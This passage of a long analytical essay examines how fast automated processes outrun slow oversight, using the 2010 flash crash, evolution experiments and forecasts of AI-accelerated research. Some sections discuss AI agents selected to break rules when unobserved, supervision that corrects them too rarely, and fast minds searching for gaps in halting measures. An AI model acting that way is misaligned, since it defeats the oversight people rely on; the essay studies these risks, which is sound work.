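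At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers stopped all trades in the E-mini for five seconds because a chain of sell orders, each setting off the next, had just moved the price by six points, which was the limit. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders during the pause. Buyers returned, and within three minutes of the restart the price had risen by 40 points. The mutual fund's program kept selling into the rising market until about 2:51.

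Individual shares had no such pause, and many kept falling. Trading firms had built pauses into their own programs so that staff could check what was happening. The staff now had to work out whether the prices were errors, whether the exchanges would cancel the trades, and whether there had been some catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Many firms withdrew from the market altogether. With so few real buyers left, some orders to sell at any price met placeholder bids of one cent, which dealers post only because they have to quote a price. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for a cent at 2:47:54.

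Most prices were back to normal by 3:00. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

Pausing worked in the futures market because it stopped buyers and sellers together. When firms paused separately, they removed buyers while sell orders kept arriving. The NYSE's own rules did little better. Duffy said that the exchange halted its automatic trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 but that the price kept falling for another 83 seconds, probably because orders went to exchanges without the same rule. CME Group has an interest in praising its own safeguard, and nobody can be sure what would have happened without it, but the regulators' staffs also date the recovery from the five-second pause.

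No program had to malfunction for the crash to happen. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade, and found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three days before it. These traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants.

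### Crashes too fast to see

After the flash crash of May 2010, the data firm Nanex searched its records for smaller, similar events and found thousands. The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues, including Nanex's founder, analysed them in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013). According to *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* (Levine, Hale and Floridi, 2017), an event counted if a single stock's price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. Johnson's team found 18,520 such crashes and spikes between 2006 and 2011, or about a dozen per trading day, most of which ended before a person could have acted.

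Johnson's team proposed that a market changes character when agents outnumber strategies and have too little time to process information. A trader with an hour can study company accounts, the news and other markets, so a thousand traders may follow a thousand different strategies, and their orders partly cancel out. A program with a few milliseconds can use little beyond the latest prices. If that leaves only ten workable strategies, a thousand programs will split into groups of about a hundred, each following one strategy, and a whole group may sell at once.

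Checking the facts also takes time. Sandberg gives the example of oil prices jumping in 2013 after the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur war of 40 years earlier. A trader who stops to check such a signal acts too late, and once the price is moving, acting only on what is true is no longer profitable. Fast minds could have the same problem in politics. At s = 1,000, a mind has over 16 subjective minutes to think in each calendar second, but this doesn't help it much if its rivals act within a millisecond.

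Other researchers dispute how much of this comes from machines reacting to one another. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found 5,529 events in S&P 500 stocks in 2007 and 2008. In nearly 60% of them, a single order moved the best available price by at least 0.5%, which is most of the 0.8% change required by the definition. A person could have placed such an order. The events were also concentrated in shares with few standing offers and became much more common during the financial crisis. The data record times only to the second, but they are a good reason to doubt that most mini crashes come from many programs reacting to one another. People still lack control during these events, because whoever places a large order can't intervene while a computer matches it with the available offers.

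Mini crashes might set off larger ones. On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds plunged and recovered between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. Levine and colleagues counted 13 mini crashes in the three minutes before the plunge, compared with at most five in any three-minute window of the previous ten weekdays, which would be hard to explain as ordinary variation. They think programs detected trouble in the stock market and moved money into bonds. But some other event could have caused both the mini crashes and the plunge, and data from a single morning isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

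### How long the rules took to change

In January 2010, almost four months before the May crash, the SEC asked whether its rules were keeping pace with trading technology. The main protection at the time was circuit breakers, rules that halt trading after a large fall, which exchanges introduced after the crash of 1987. The Dow Jones index of large companies fell by just under 10% on 6 May, but the breakers required a fall of 20% at that time of day, so they were not triggered.

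Regulators moved quickly by their own standards. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the preliminary findings to 18 May and the final report to 30 September. After the preliminary findings, the SEC announced circuit breakers for every stock in the S&P 500, according to a New York Times article quoted in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010). Six months after the crash, an advisory panel was still considering further rules, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Flash Crash Panel Meets to Review CFTC-SEC Report* (2010). The final report took 147 days, about 47,000 times as long as the E-mini's four-and-a-half-minute fall.

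Later rules capped how far a price could move in a short period. Braun and colleagues cite evidence that such measures have had limited success, and mention another large flash crash in US stocks in February 2018. The official report on the bond market's 12-minute swing in October 2014 appeared the following July and found no single cause.

Regulators took much longer to update some rules. In November 2000, the SEC adopted a rule requiring exchanges and dealers to disclose how well they carry out orders. Over 22 years later, the SEC (2023) published a proposal to record the times of orders and trades in milliseconds or finer. By then, exchanges had been responding in less than a millisecond for at least 13 years.

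The basic law changed even less. In 1975 Congress set five goals for a national market system, including fair competition between exchanges and public information about prices. Those goals still guided the SEC in 2010, even though the fastest exchanges by then worked thousands of times faster than a trading floor.

### Controllers and what they control

Sandberg uses automated trading as one example in his account of "time compression". He starts from the premise that only relative speed matters, so nothing would change if everything sped up equally. Problems arise when a controller, such as a thermostat, a helmsman or a regulator, falls behind the thing it controls. A helmsman who reacts late oversteers, and the boat swings from side to side. If conditions change faster still, he loses control of the boat.

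For a simple case, control theory gives an exact condition. Let x be the size of a disturbance that grows by itself at a rate r, such as a spiral of falling prices. A regulator pushes back with strength k, but responds to the disturbance as it was τ days ago:

x′(t) = r·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)

The regulator can make the disturbance die away only if rτ is below 1. Suppose the disturbance grows by 1% a day and the regulator takes 30 days to respond. Then rτ is 0.3, so control is possible. If the disturbance grows ten times faster, rτ is 3, and no value of k works, because a weak response doesn't stop the growth and a strong one overshoots. If the regulator also became ten times faster, rτ would return to 0.3.

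Regulators who react too slowly can write rules that computers apply automatically, such as circuit breakers, which Sandberg describes as a way of speeding up governance in one small domain. But somebody has to know in advance what circuit breakers should measure, and they miss anything that nobody foresaw. On 6 May the E-mini's safeguard measured something useful, while the market-wide breakers missed a crash in which Accenture sold for a cent. The mutual fund's program had a similar weakness because it tracked trading volume, which stayed high while the buyers disappeared.

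Human societies also depend on layers that change at different rates. Fashions and social norms can change quickly, policies and laws change more slowly, and constitutions change slowest. Slow layers can guide fast ones as long as people working in each layer understand what is happening in the next. Sandberg thinks that regulators' failure to understand new kinds of financial products may have contributed to the financial crisis.

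He compares slow governments to empires. An empire may lose a province that can raise an army before soldiers arrive from the capital. Rulers could avoid this by letting local governors act on their own, much as the exchange's computers could stop trading without approval from Washington. But a governor with an army can rebel too. An automatic pause is safer because it can't rebel, although a government of fast minds might need governors who could exercise judgement.

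Better computers would not remove all the delays. Nothing can send a signal faster than light, and large machines respond slowly because their parts take time to move. The table shows how long some delays would feel to fast minds.

| Delay | Calendar time | At s = 1,000 | At s = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light signal to the other side of the Earth and back, along the surface | 0.13 seconds | 2 minutes | 1.5 days |
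| Trading pause in the E-mini | 5 seconds | 83 minutes | 58 days |
| One-hour drive to a data centre | 1 hour | 6 weeks | 114 years |
| Final report on the 2010 crash | 147 days | 400 years | 400,000 years |

At s = 1,000, a worldwide government could still exchange messages with its provinces easily, but rebels an hour's drive from the police would have six subjective weeks to prepare for their arrival. At s = 1,000,000, messages would be slow too. Very fast minds might therefore find it hard to maintain large states, and local groups would have more reason to break away. This would speed up political change among them, even though light and machinery would move at the same speed as before.

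### Why human law held

The main share indices ended 6 May 2010 only about 3% below the previous day's close, and regulators had lost none of their authority over the market. One explanation is that people could still stop trading and undo its results. Stock trades in 2010 took three working days to settle, so the exchanges could cancel the worst ones before shares and money changed hands. A slow authority can govern a fast process if it can still reverse the results when it acts.

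People also had authority over the speed of trading. The SEC had helped make trading faster by withdrawing protection from manual quotes, and governments can slow it again. Sandberg mentions proposals for compulsory delays on stock markets. On this view, humans could also govern fast minds, provided they could still halt them and kept important transfers slow enough to reverse.

But the trading programs had no political aims. None of them tried to keep trading during the pause, hide assets from regulators or win control of the exchange. Their owners had political interests, but they lobbied and went to court at human speed and needed those same courts to protect their profits.

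The programs did a lot of damage without wanting anything, so their lack of aims doesn't fully explain the outcome. People who sold shares for a cent got them back only because the exchanges could cancel trades. Still, nobody has tested the power to halt trading against participants determined to resist it. When the NYSE halted its automatic trading in certain stocks, routine instructions to find a buyer elsewhere were enough to defeat the measure. Minds that wanted to resist could search for such gaps on purpose, and at s = 1,000 a five-second pause would give them 83 subjective minutes to do it.

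Buyers also had a reason to return once they trusted the data, because the companies' underlying value had barely changed. Accenture, for example, had the same clients, staff and contracts at 3:00 as at 2:40, so its business was worth about the same. Levine and colleagues count five major flash crashes in American markets between 2010 and 2015, none of which overturned the ownership of American companies.

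Political power often has no such underlying value. A government depends partly on people expecting others to obey it. If enough soldiers and officials stop expecting this, the government may fall even though the country's farms and factories are unchanged. Exchanges could cancel 20,000 trades because they were still in charge that evening, but after a successful coup, the new rulers would decide which of the day's events to undo.

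## Generation time and the formation of species

Advanced AI agents might copy, edit and replace one another within hours, whereas the trading programs of May 2010 did not change while they traded. Living things provide by far the longest record of the effects of short generations. Flies breed faster than elephants, so one might expect them to evolve faster and split into new species more often. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applies this reasoning to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He writes that the important thing for evolution is "not absolute time, but the number of generations that pass", and that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. A billion in 80 years would be one every two and a half seconds.

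If he is right, groups of AI agents could soon differ from one another, and from the AIs that people first built, as much as separate species do. That would be bad for human owners, because the shared law that Hanson and Assadi expect to protect them works only if the parties can still predict and understand each other.

### Selection, isolation and new species

Natural selection needs three conditions, which Hendrycks takes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. The members of a population must vary, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Suppose one animal in a million carries a new variant, and carriers leave 10% more offspring than the rest. Carriers make up half the population after about 145 generations. That takes about 12 years if a generation lasts a month, but about 3,600 years if it lasts 25 years, as in humans. In this case,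 generation time matters as Hendrycks says.

Selection can change a whole species without splitting it. In most animals and plants, a split starts when a barrier, such as a new river, divides a population and the two halves stop interbreeding. Each half then accumulates its own mutations. A mutation that is harmless among the genes of its own half may work badly with genes from the other half, and after enough of these mismatches, hybrids are sterile or die young. The halves can then no longer merge, and biologists count them as two species. If the river dries up before then, the halves interbreed and the differences between them shrink.

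### Eighty thousand generations in a flask

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestral strain. As Lenski explains in *Introduction to the Long-Term Evolution Experiment (LTEE)*, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh sugar solution every day. Within hours the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes six and two-thirds generations, and then run out of sugar. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze samples that they can later thaw and grow in competition with their descendants. The populations reached 80,000 generations in August 2024 and 82,500 in November 2025, according to *LTEE Updates* (2025).

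At 25 years per generation, people would need two million years to go through 80,000 generations. Texas Scientist's *A 75,000–Generation Contrast* compares the change in the bacteria to the difference between people today and their ancestors of 1.5 million years ago, who were just learning to control fire. Our ancestors changed more over about the same number of generations. They acquired much larger brains, speech and farming, while the bacteria mostly got better at living on sugar in a flask.

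They also improved more and more slowly. To measure fitness, researchers put an evolved population and a reference strain in the same flask and compare their growth rates. Measurements from the first 50,000 generations fit the formula

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

where w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations. The formula has no upper limit, but it flattens quickly. Fitness reaches 1.5 times the ancestor's after about 14,000 generations and twice the ancestor's only after about 286,000, which the experiment would reach around the year 2110. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested the formula against later samples. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, fitness rose by 5.1%. The formula had predicted 3.9%, and a rival formula with an upper limit had predicted 1.3%. One reason for the slowdown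 is that a helpful mutation adds less to a bacterium that is already well adapted.

Fitness in this experiment means success against competitors in a shared flask. *The stagnation paradox* points out that when the evolved populations grow on their own, they yield fewer cells than their ancestor did. AI agents could similarly spend thousands of generations getting better at beating one another, with little effect on anything else.

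Lenski's team keeps conditions in the flasks constant, but political agents would keep facing new problems because their rivals are also changing. The agents' evolution might therefore not slow down as the bacteria's did.

The twelve populations did not diverge much by evolving separately either. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that a typical population gained about 70% in fitness over 50,000 generations, while a typical pair of populations differed by only a few percent. One population did split into two lineages, which have lived side by side for over 40,000 generations. No barrier separated them, but one is better at using the sugar and the other at using acetate, a waste product. *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* reports that no third strain displaced them for more than 14,000 generations.

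The most striking change came at around generation 31,000, after 15 years, when some cells in one population began to feed on citrate. This chemical was plentiful in the flasks from the start, but *E. coli* normally can't feed on it when oxygen is present. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) describe in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* how the descendants of these cells took over the population and then diversified, since nothing else was using this food. They say it is unclear why the change took so long. Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations* reports that none of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability by August 2024. The ability therefore evolved once in about 900,000 generations across all twelve populations.

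Minnich and Hovde, in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, argue that citrate use evolved slowly and rarely because the ancestor lacked a working copy of a key gene. They expect that another laboratory strain would have evolved it rapidly in all twelve flasks. Nobody has rerun the experiment with such a strain, but if they are right, that one gene made more difference than the tens of thousands of generations that followed.

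### The same two million years

Bacteria don't form species in the way animals do, so we can't use the flasks to learn how quickly fast breeders split. Hedges, Marin and colleagues (2014), in *Tree of life reveals clock-like speciation and diversification*, used published DNA studies to estimate how long animals and plants take to form new species. For each species they took two dates: the oldest split between populations that can still interbreed, and the split from the nearest separate species. The first split was too recent to have produced a new species and the second was long enough ago to have done so, so the time needed must lie between the two. The most common value was 2.1 million years for vertebrates, 2.2 million for arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) and 2.7 million for plants.

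In two million years, an insect with ten generations a year goes through 20 million generations, and a large mammal that breeds at 20 goes through 100,000. If the rate of species formation depended only on the number of generations, the insect would form new species 200 times as fast. The estimates rule out a difference that large between the groups, but there could be a smaller one, because each group contains both fast and slow breeders. Bacteria breed fastest of all, yet their closely related species separated 50 to 100 times longer ago than those in the other groups. However, biologists define bacterial species differently, and Hedges and colleagues left bacteria out of the main comparison.

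DNA tends to change faster in species with short generations, but by less than the difference in generation time would suggest. A mouse can breed at two or three months old, while a person usually has children after two or three decades, about a hundred times later. Yet mouse DNA has changed only a few times faster per year than human DNA. Many mutations happen when cells copy their DNA, and the cells that produce sperm copy theirs many more times before a man has children than before a male mouse breeds. Each human generation therefore passes on more new mutations, which makes up for much of the difference in generation time.

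Hedges and colleagues argue that isolated populations slowly build up incompatible genes and become separate species if they stay apart long enough. Most don't stay apart that long, because climates and sea levels change and barriers come and go. Each time the populations meet again, the process starts over. The average branch in their tree of life lasts four to five million years before it splits, about twice as long as a successful split takes. The environment largely determines how many isolated populations become new species.

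The cichlid fishes of Lake Victoria in East Africa have formed species very quickly, but not because their generations are short. About 500 species live in the lake, which was dry until roughly 15,000 years ago. Going from one species to 500 takes at least nine rounds of splitting, or one about every 1,700 years. Other fish in the lake breed about as quickly and have formed few species. The cichlids entered a new lake with many unfilled niches, and their ancestors were hybrids that carried an unusual amount of genetic variation. Females also choose mates by colour, which keeps otherwise similar fish from interbreeding. Where pollution has clouded the water so that females can't see the colours, some species have begun to merge again.

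Hedges and colleagues would probably not accept many of these fish as species. They write that most described species separated by only tens of thousands of years are not real species, because the populations could still merge. The looser definition is more useful for politics, because two factions that refuse to deal with each other can go to war even if they could, in principle, have been reconciled.

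Species that breed quickly can also stay the same for very long periods. Many shellfish in the fossil record bred every year or two for millions of years and hardly changed shape. Under the theory of punctuated equilibrium, which *Ancient technology and punctuated change* applies to early metalworking, species stay essentially unchanged between rare, rapid bursts in which new ones form. Generation time limits how quickly selection can act, but it doesn't predict when a burst will come, because a burst also needs an opening, such as an empty lake, and useful variants to fill it.

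### Why short-term rates mislead

The strong claim about fast minds multiplies a rate of change from human history by s. In the 1980s the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich found that evolutionary rates come out lower when they are measured over longer intervals, which is a problem for this kind of extrapolation. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, found the same pattern in human technology. He compared 503 rates of change in animal bodies with 573 rates for artefacts, such as the width of arrowheads and the thickness of pots. The table shows the typical change in size he found over each interval.

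| Interval | Animal bodies | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% | 1% |
| 1 year | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 years | 6% | 42% |

An animal trait changes by about four times as much in 1,000 years as in one. If it kept up its one-year rate for all 1,000 years, it would grow more than two-million-fold. Many changes reverse, as when an arrowhead widens in one decade and narrows in the next. Others run into limits, since an arrowhead that is too wide flies badly.

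If customs in a society at s = 1,000 followed Perreault's curve for artefacts in subjective time, they would change about 19 times as much in a calendar year as ours do, which is far less than 1,000 times.

This comparison is more reassuring about customs than about property. A measure of net change leaves out upheavals that are later reversed. If a country overthrows its king and seizes the great estates, then restores the monarchy 20 years later, it may end up close to where it started, but the families who lost their land may never get it back.

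Perreault's main result was that culture changes faster than biology, by a factor of nearly six over 1,000 years. It was still faster when he measured change per generation, counting a human generation as 20 years. People can improve a tool on purpose and pass the improvement on, and they learn from strangers and friends as well as parents. A long-lived species with culture can therefore adapt about as quickly as a short-lived one.

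Culture can also stay the same. Smiths have made Japanese swords in essentially the same way for nearly 700 years, and groups often punish members who break with custom. *Game-Changing Innovations* models cultural change and finds that it can happen gradually or in sudden bursts. The paper also warns that gaps in the archaeological record can make gradual change look like a burst.

### What would count as a generation

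Each time a bacterium divides, a new generation starts, but it is much less clear what counts as a new generation of AI agents. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) distinguishes changes to an agent's underlying model, its memory and its tools. An operator can start another copy of an agent within seconds, but selection requires differences, and identical copies have none. An agent can rewrite its own notes in minutes, while a company needs weeks or months to train a large new model. Hendrycks's billions of generations would therefore have to consist of small edits, and an agent that edits its notes is more like a person changing their mind than a new generation.

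*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) avoids this problem by using the intensity of selection, which measures how quickly agents copy their peers' successful behaviour and how quickly users drop some agents and developers replace them. Agents could imitate one another at digital speed, but users and developers choose at human speed unless they delegate the choice.

The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites to justify applying Darwinism beyond biology, separates selection from deliberate change:

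Δz̄ = (Cov(w, z) + E(w·δ)) / w̄

Here z is some trait of an agent, w is the number of successors the agent leaves, and δ is the difference in the trait between the agent and its successors. A bar marks an average. The first term, the covariance of w and z, is the effect of selection. The second is the average effect of everything that makes successors differ from their predecessors, including the work of designers.

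Suppose that half of all agents break rules when they expect to get away with it, and that these agents leave 10% more successors than the others. Selection alone raises their share from 50% to 52.4% in one generation. If developers find and correct 5% of the rule-breakers' successors in each generation, this more than cancels the advantage, and the share falls to 49.8%.

But developers have to make the correction every generation. If they correct agents only once a year, rule-breakers make up 76% of the population by the first correction when a new generation arrives every month, and practically all of it when one arrives every day. Generation time therefore matters a great deal when selection speeds up and supervision does not, as in the outrunning claim.

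AI agents could also change faster than their number of generations suggests. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares natural selection with two other processes. In the first, agents pass on improvements they have learned. In the second, they also create and choose among variants of themselves. When learning works well enough, the first process adapts faster than natural selection, and the second adapts faster still. Selection alone is slow when the better-adapted lineage starts out rare, like the variant that needed 145 generations to reach half the population. A software update could give every agent the same improvement in one step.

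Lineages of AI agents can also merge, unlike animal species whose hybrids are sterile. Developers can sometimes average the parameters of two models trained from the same ancestor. They can also train a model on another model's output even if the two have different designs, so no AI lineage is as isolated as a species of mammal.

The bacteria in Lenski's experiment have stayed in twelve separate lineages only because people work to keep them apart. When researchers suspect that cells from one flask have got into another, they restart the affected population from an earlier frozen sample. Barrick Lab notes that the citrate-using population was 2,500 generations behind the others in 2024 because of such incidents. Developers who keep old versions of their models can undo changes in the same way, as long as they still control the computers that the newer versions run on.

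### Whether speed could keep groups apart

Caplan expects ems to form a separate identity within a few of their own generations, and a difference in speed could encourage this. Population genetics has a simple model of how much contact keeps two groups similar. If M migrants arrive per generation, the share of random genetic variation that lies between the groups settles at about

1 / (1 + 4M)

Group size cancels out of the formula, so one migrant per generation keeps even large populations fairly similar. If one migrant arrives each calendar day from a slower group, fewer migrants arrive per generation as generations get shorter.

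| Length of a generation | Migrants per generation | Variation between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 365 | 0.07% |
| 1 month | 30 | 0.8% |
| 1 day | 1 | 20% |
| 1 hour | 0.04 | 86% |

The model describes random changes in sexually reproducing species, which take many generations to build up in large populations. AI agents would exchange ideas, programs and habits instead of genes, and they could change on purpose. Still, the model's basic point probably applies to them, because a fixed amount of contact per calendar year has less effect on a group that renews itself more often.

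Contact could also become lopsided, and the fast group might understand the slow one well while the slow group no longer understands it. Fast agents could read everything a slow group publishes almost as soon as it appears. Humans could not keep up with what the fast agents publish, because a society at s = 1,000 holds 11 months of debate while they sleep for eight hours.

Groups at intermediate speeds could help prevent a complete break. With Hanson's standard em speeds, three steps cover most of the distance from human speed to s = 1,000. Each group would only have to keep in touch with the groups closest to it in speed. Some animal populations form similar chains, in which each can interbreed with the next but the two at the ends can't interbreed with each other. But such a chain can break in the middle, and humans would need every link to stay connected to the fastest group.

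### Domesticated or feral

Hendrycks is more concerned with what AIs will be like than with how many kinds there will be. He expects selection to produce selfish AIs, meaning AIs that spread at the expense of humans, whether or not they intend to. In his example, most companies tell their agents not to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells its agents not to get caught. That company's agents have more options, so they earn more, and other companies copy them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the argument and adds an example in which an AI behaves selfishly by helping people build smarter but less understandable AIs. This weakens human control, even if the AI only does what people asked.

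The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered Hendrycks by comparing AI development to domestication. Farmers choose which cows to breed, often for docility, rather than waiting to see which survive. In a Siberian experiment that began in 1959, researchers bred only the tamest foxes, and within ten generations some were seeking out human company. Selection worked quickly, but in the direction people had chosen. Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs would be dangerous if they started to reproduce and compete without human supervision.

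The argument has continued since. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) cites a paper that presents "evolvable AI" as the threat of a new major transition in evolution, a response titled *Domesticated, not feral*, and a reply to Boudry that calls the threat too serious to leave to intuition.

Dogs are good evidence for Boudry's side. Breeders have produced animals as different as the chihuahua and the Great Dane, yet after at least 15,000 years of domestication, dogs can still interbreed with wolves, and breeding hasn't created a new species that people can't control.

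The comparison with dogs is weaker for AI because buyers may not want docility. A family wants a dog that doesn't bite, but a company may want an agent that wins contracts by any means it can hide. Hendrycks also expects AIs to take over the development of later AIs, so people would no longer be the breeders. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* similarly warns that AI systems could make improvements faster than anyone can assess their safety. A dog breeder sees every litter, but if a new generation of AI agents arrives every day, someone who inspects them once a year sees only one generation in 365.

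## A century of technology in a decade

People can fall behind even if no machine thinks faster than they do. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) forecast that AI systems will do the work of so many researchers that a century of technological progress happens in ten years. They expect human judgement, elections and treaty talks to continue at roughly their present pace. Their forecast is a detailed version of the outrunning claim, and it requires technological progress to become only ten times faster.

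### Counting AI researchers

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who could make the same contribution. AI companies keep buying chips, so the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. Running a model of a given ability also gets about ten times cheaper each year. In late 2022 a million tokens from GPT-3.5 cost $20, and by early 2025 a better model produced them for about four cents. Together, these trends let companies run 25 times as many AI workers each year as the year before. That is an increase of 2,400% a year, 600 times the growth rate of the number of human researchers, which is about 4%.

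At this rate, the starting point hardly matters. Suppose companies could run the equivalent of 100,000 expert researchers. This AI workforce would match the world's ten million human researchers after about 17 months, and the whole human population after three and a half years, even if every AI thought at human speed (s = 1).

The fall in cost is the weakest part of the estimate. It is based on the price of matching an old model, GPT-3.5, on a test of general knowledge, and no number of copies of that model could do the work of a research team. Costs may fall more slowly for the skills that research needs.

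In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case, companies can't make their training runs any larger once AI matches human researchers, and research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the following decade. (Elsewhere they give the conservative total as ten-billion-fold, which doesn't match their own table.) They give roughly even odds to a feedback loop in which AI researchers improve AI software at an accelerating rate. Their aggressive case includes this loop, and research effort grows a hundred-trillion-fold over the decade.

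### From effort to progress

Research effort doesn't turn into progress one for one. Ideas get harder to find as a field advances, and people who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. A common economic model includes both effects:

g = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate of technology A, R is research effort and c is a constant. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a λ below 1 means that some effort is duplication. If technology has advanced steadily while research effort grew by 4% a year, β cancels out. Ten years in which effort grows F-fold then bring this many years of progress at the present pace:

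Y = ln(1 + (0.04/m)(F^λ − 1)) / (0.04λ), where m = ln(F)/10

| Growth in research effort over ten years | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600-fold | 91 years | 45 years | 22 years |
| 10,000-fold | 152 years | 83 years | 33 years |
| 10-million-fold | 311 years | 219 years | 86 years |

MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a century of progress in a decade requires at least a 600-fold rise, and that their conservative case brings over three hundred years of progress. Both figures are close to those in the λ = 1 column. But their conclusion still holds if researchers duplicate much of each other's work. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers produces only 41% more ideas, and the conservative case still brings two centuries of progress.

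But the equation ignores bottlenecks such as drug trials and high-energy physics experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that simulations could replace some experiments and that AIs could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the rest. They allow for any remaining delay by requiring ten times as much research effort. This allowance seems too simple because, as in Amdahl's law, a step that can't be sped up limits the overall pace no matter how much extra thinking AIs do.

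Their better answer is that progress can be uneven. Mathematics, computer science and other fields that need few experiments could advance much faster than medicine. That might be worse for political stability than an even speed-up, since tools for hacking, surveillance and persuasion would arrive long before most cures.

### The years 1925 to 1935

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a tenfold pace by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. Astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War lasts seven months, and 30 newly independent states write constitutions within a year. The Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that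 a decision forced within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

In this version, politics speeds up along with technology, which is the strong claim with a factor of ten. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect this. Like Sandberg, they are concerned with relative speed, so they also describe a century in which technology advances at its real pace but people are awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. This means people live at s = 0.1 relative to technology. The missile crisis still lasts 13 days, but Kennedy is awake for less than 22 hours of it.

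How much upheaval such a decade would bring depends on what drives upheavals. If they come on average once per calendar century, the chance of a decade without one is 90%, but if they come once per century's worth of technological progress, it is 37%. Clauset's record of wars favours the 90% figure, since wars between states did not become more frequent as economies grew. But that record leaves out near misses, and if history had moved ten times as fast, there would have been more than one nuclear close call a year.

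### Decisions that can't wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that if superintelligent AI is coming, people could leave some problems for it to solve and concentrate on making it safe. Nanotechnology, for example, will probably arrive so late that preparing for it now has little value. But other problems will arise before superintelligence can help. A politician or company boss could use moderately capable AI to seize power, and any superintelligence that came later would work for that person.

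Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The US and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of future resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them. Once one country has won, it has no reason to sign. Better advice can't restore the uncertainty that made both sides willing, so this bargain is especially hard to postpone. But an early agreement helps only if the winner can't break it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very difficult.

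Other steps are just slow. Countries can take years to negotiate a treaty, and superintelligence might not shorten the talks much. A president who begins a four-year term at the start of a tenfold speed-up will govern through 40 years' worth of new technology. What leaders know when the speed-up begins will therefore matter a great deal, and so will their access to AI advice. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote their paper, American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs couldn't easily use the most powerful models available to the public.

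### From invention to use

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a similar forecast about biology in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expected AI to bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years, and called this the "compressed 21st century". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes the earlier essay as a dream of a civilisation that had already dealt with AI's risks.

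In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei gives a reason to doubt the timetable. A drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process. Suppose AI discovers a century's worth of drugs at an even rate over ten years, and each takes seven and a half years to approve. Only the drugs discovered in the first two and a half years, or 25 years' worth, would reach patients by the end of the decade.

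Amodei thinks regulators could shorten the process. Drugs that work better need smaller trials, and computer models might replace some animal tests and control groups. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence they would need to accept such methods, so that they don't keep requiring unnecessary tests for years after the methods work.

The blogger Scott Alexander estimates separately how fast AI will improve and how fast it will spread. In *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The table shows how much longer he expects other milestones to take.

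| Milestone after AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | no estimate |
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI with its own labs and factories could advance technology by a century in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |

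In most of the futures he considers, AI surpasses the greatest human minds before many offices adopt AI that matches their ordinary staff.

Alexander sees a difficulty with fitting a century of technology into one year, which is ten times faster than MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast. Inventors depend on many people tinkering with the latest technology before the next step becomes possible. If each step takes more than a year to spread, nobody can take a hundred steps in one year, however intelligent they are. He answers that people discovered more in the year from 2025 to 2026 than in the century after 4100 BC, so a speed-up of this size must be possible in theory. But that speed-up took 6,000 years, and he is describing one that might take a decade.

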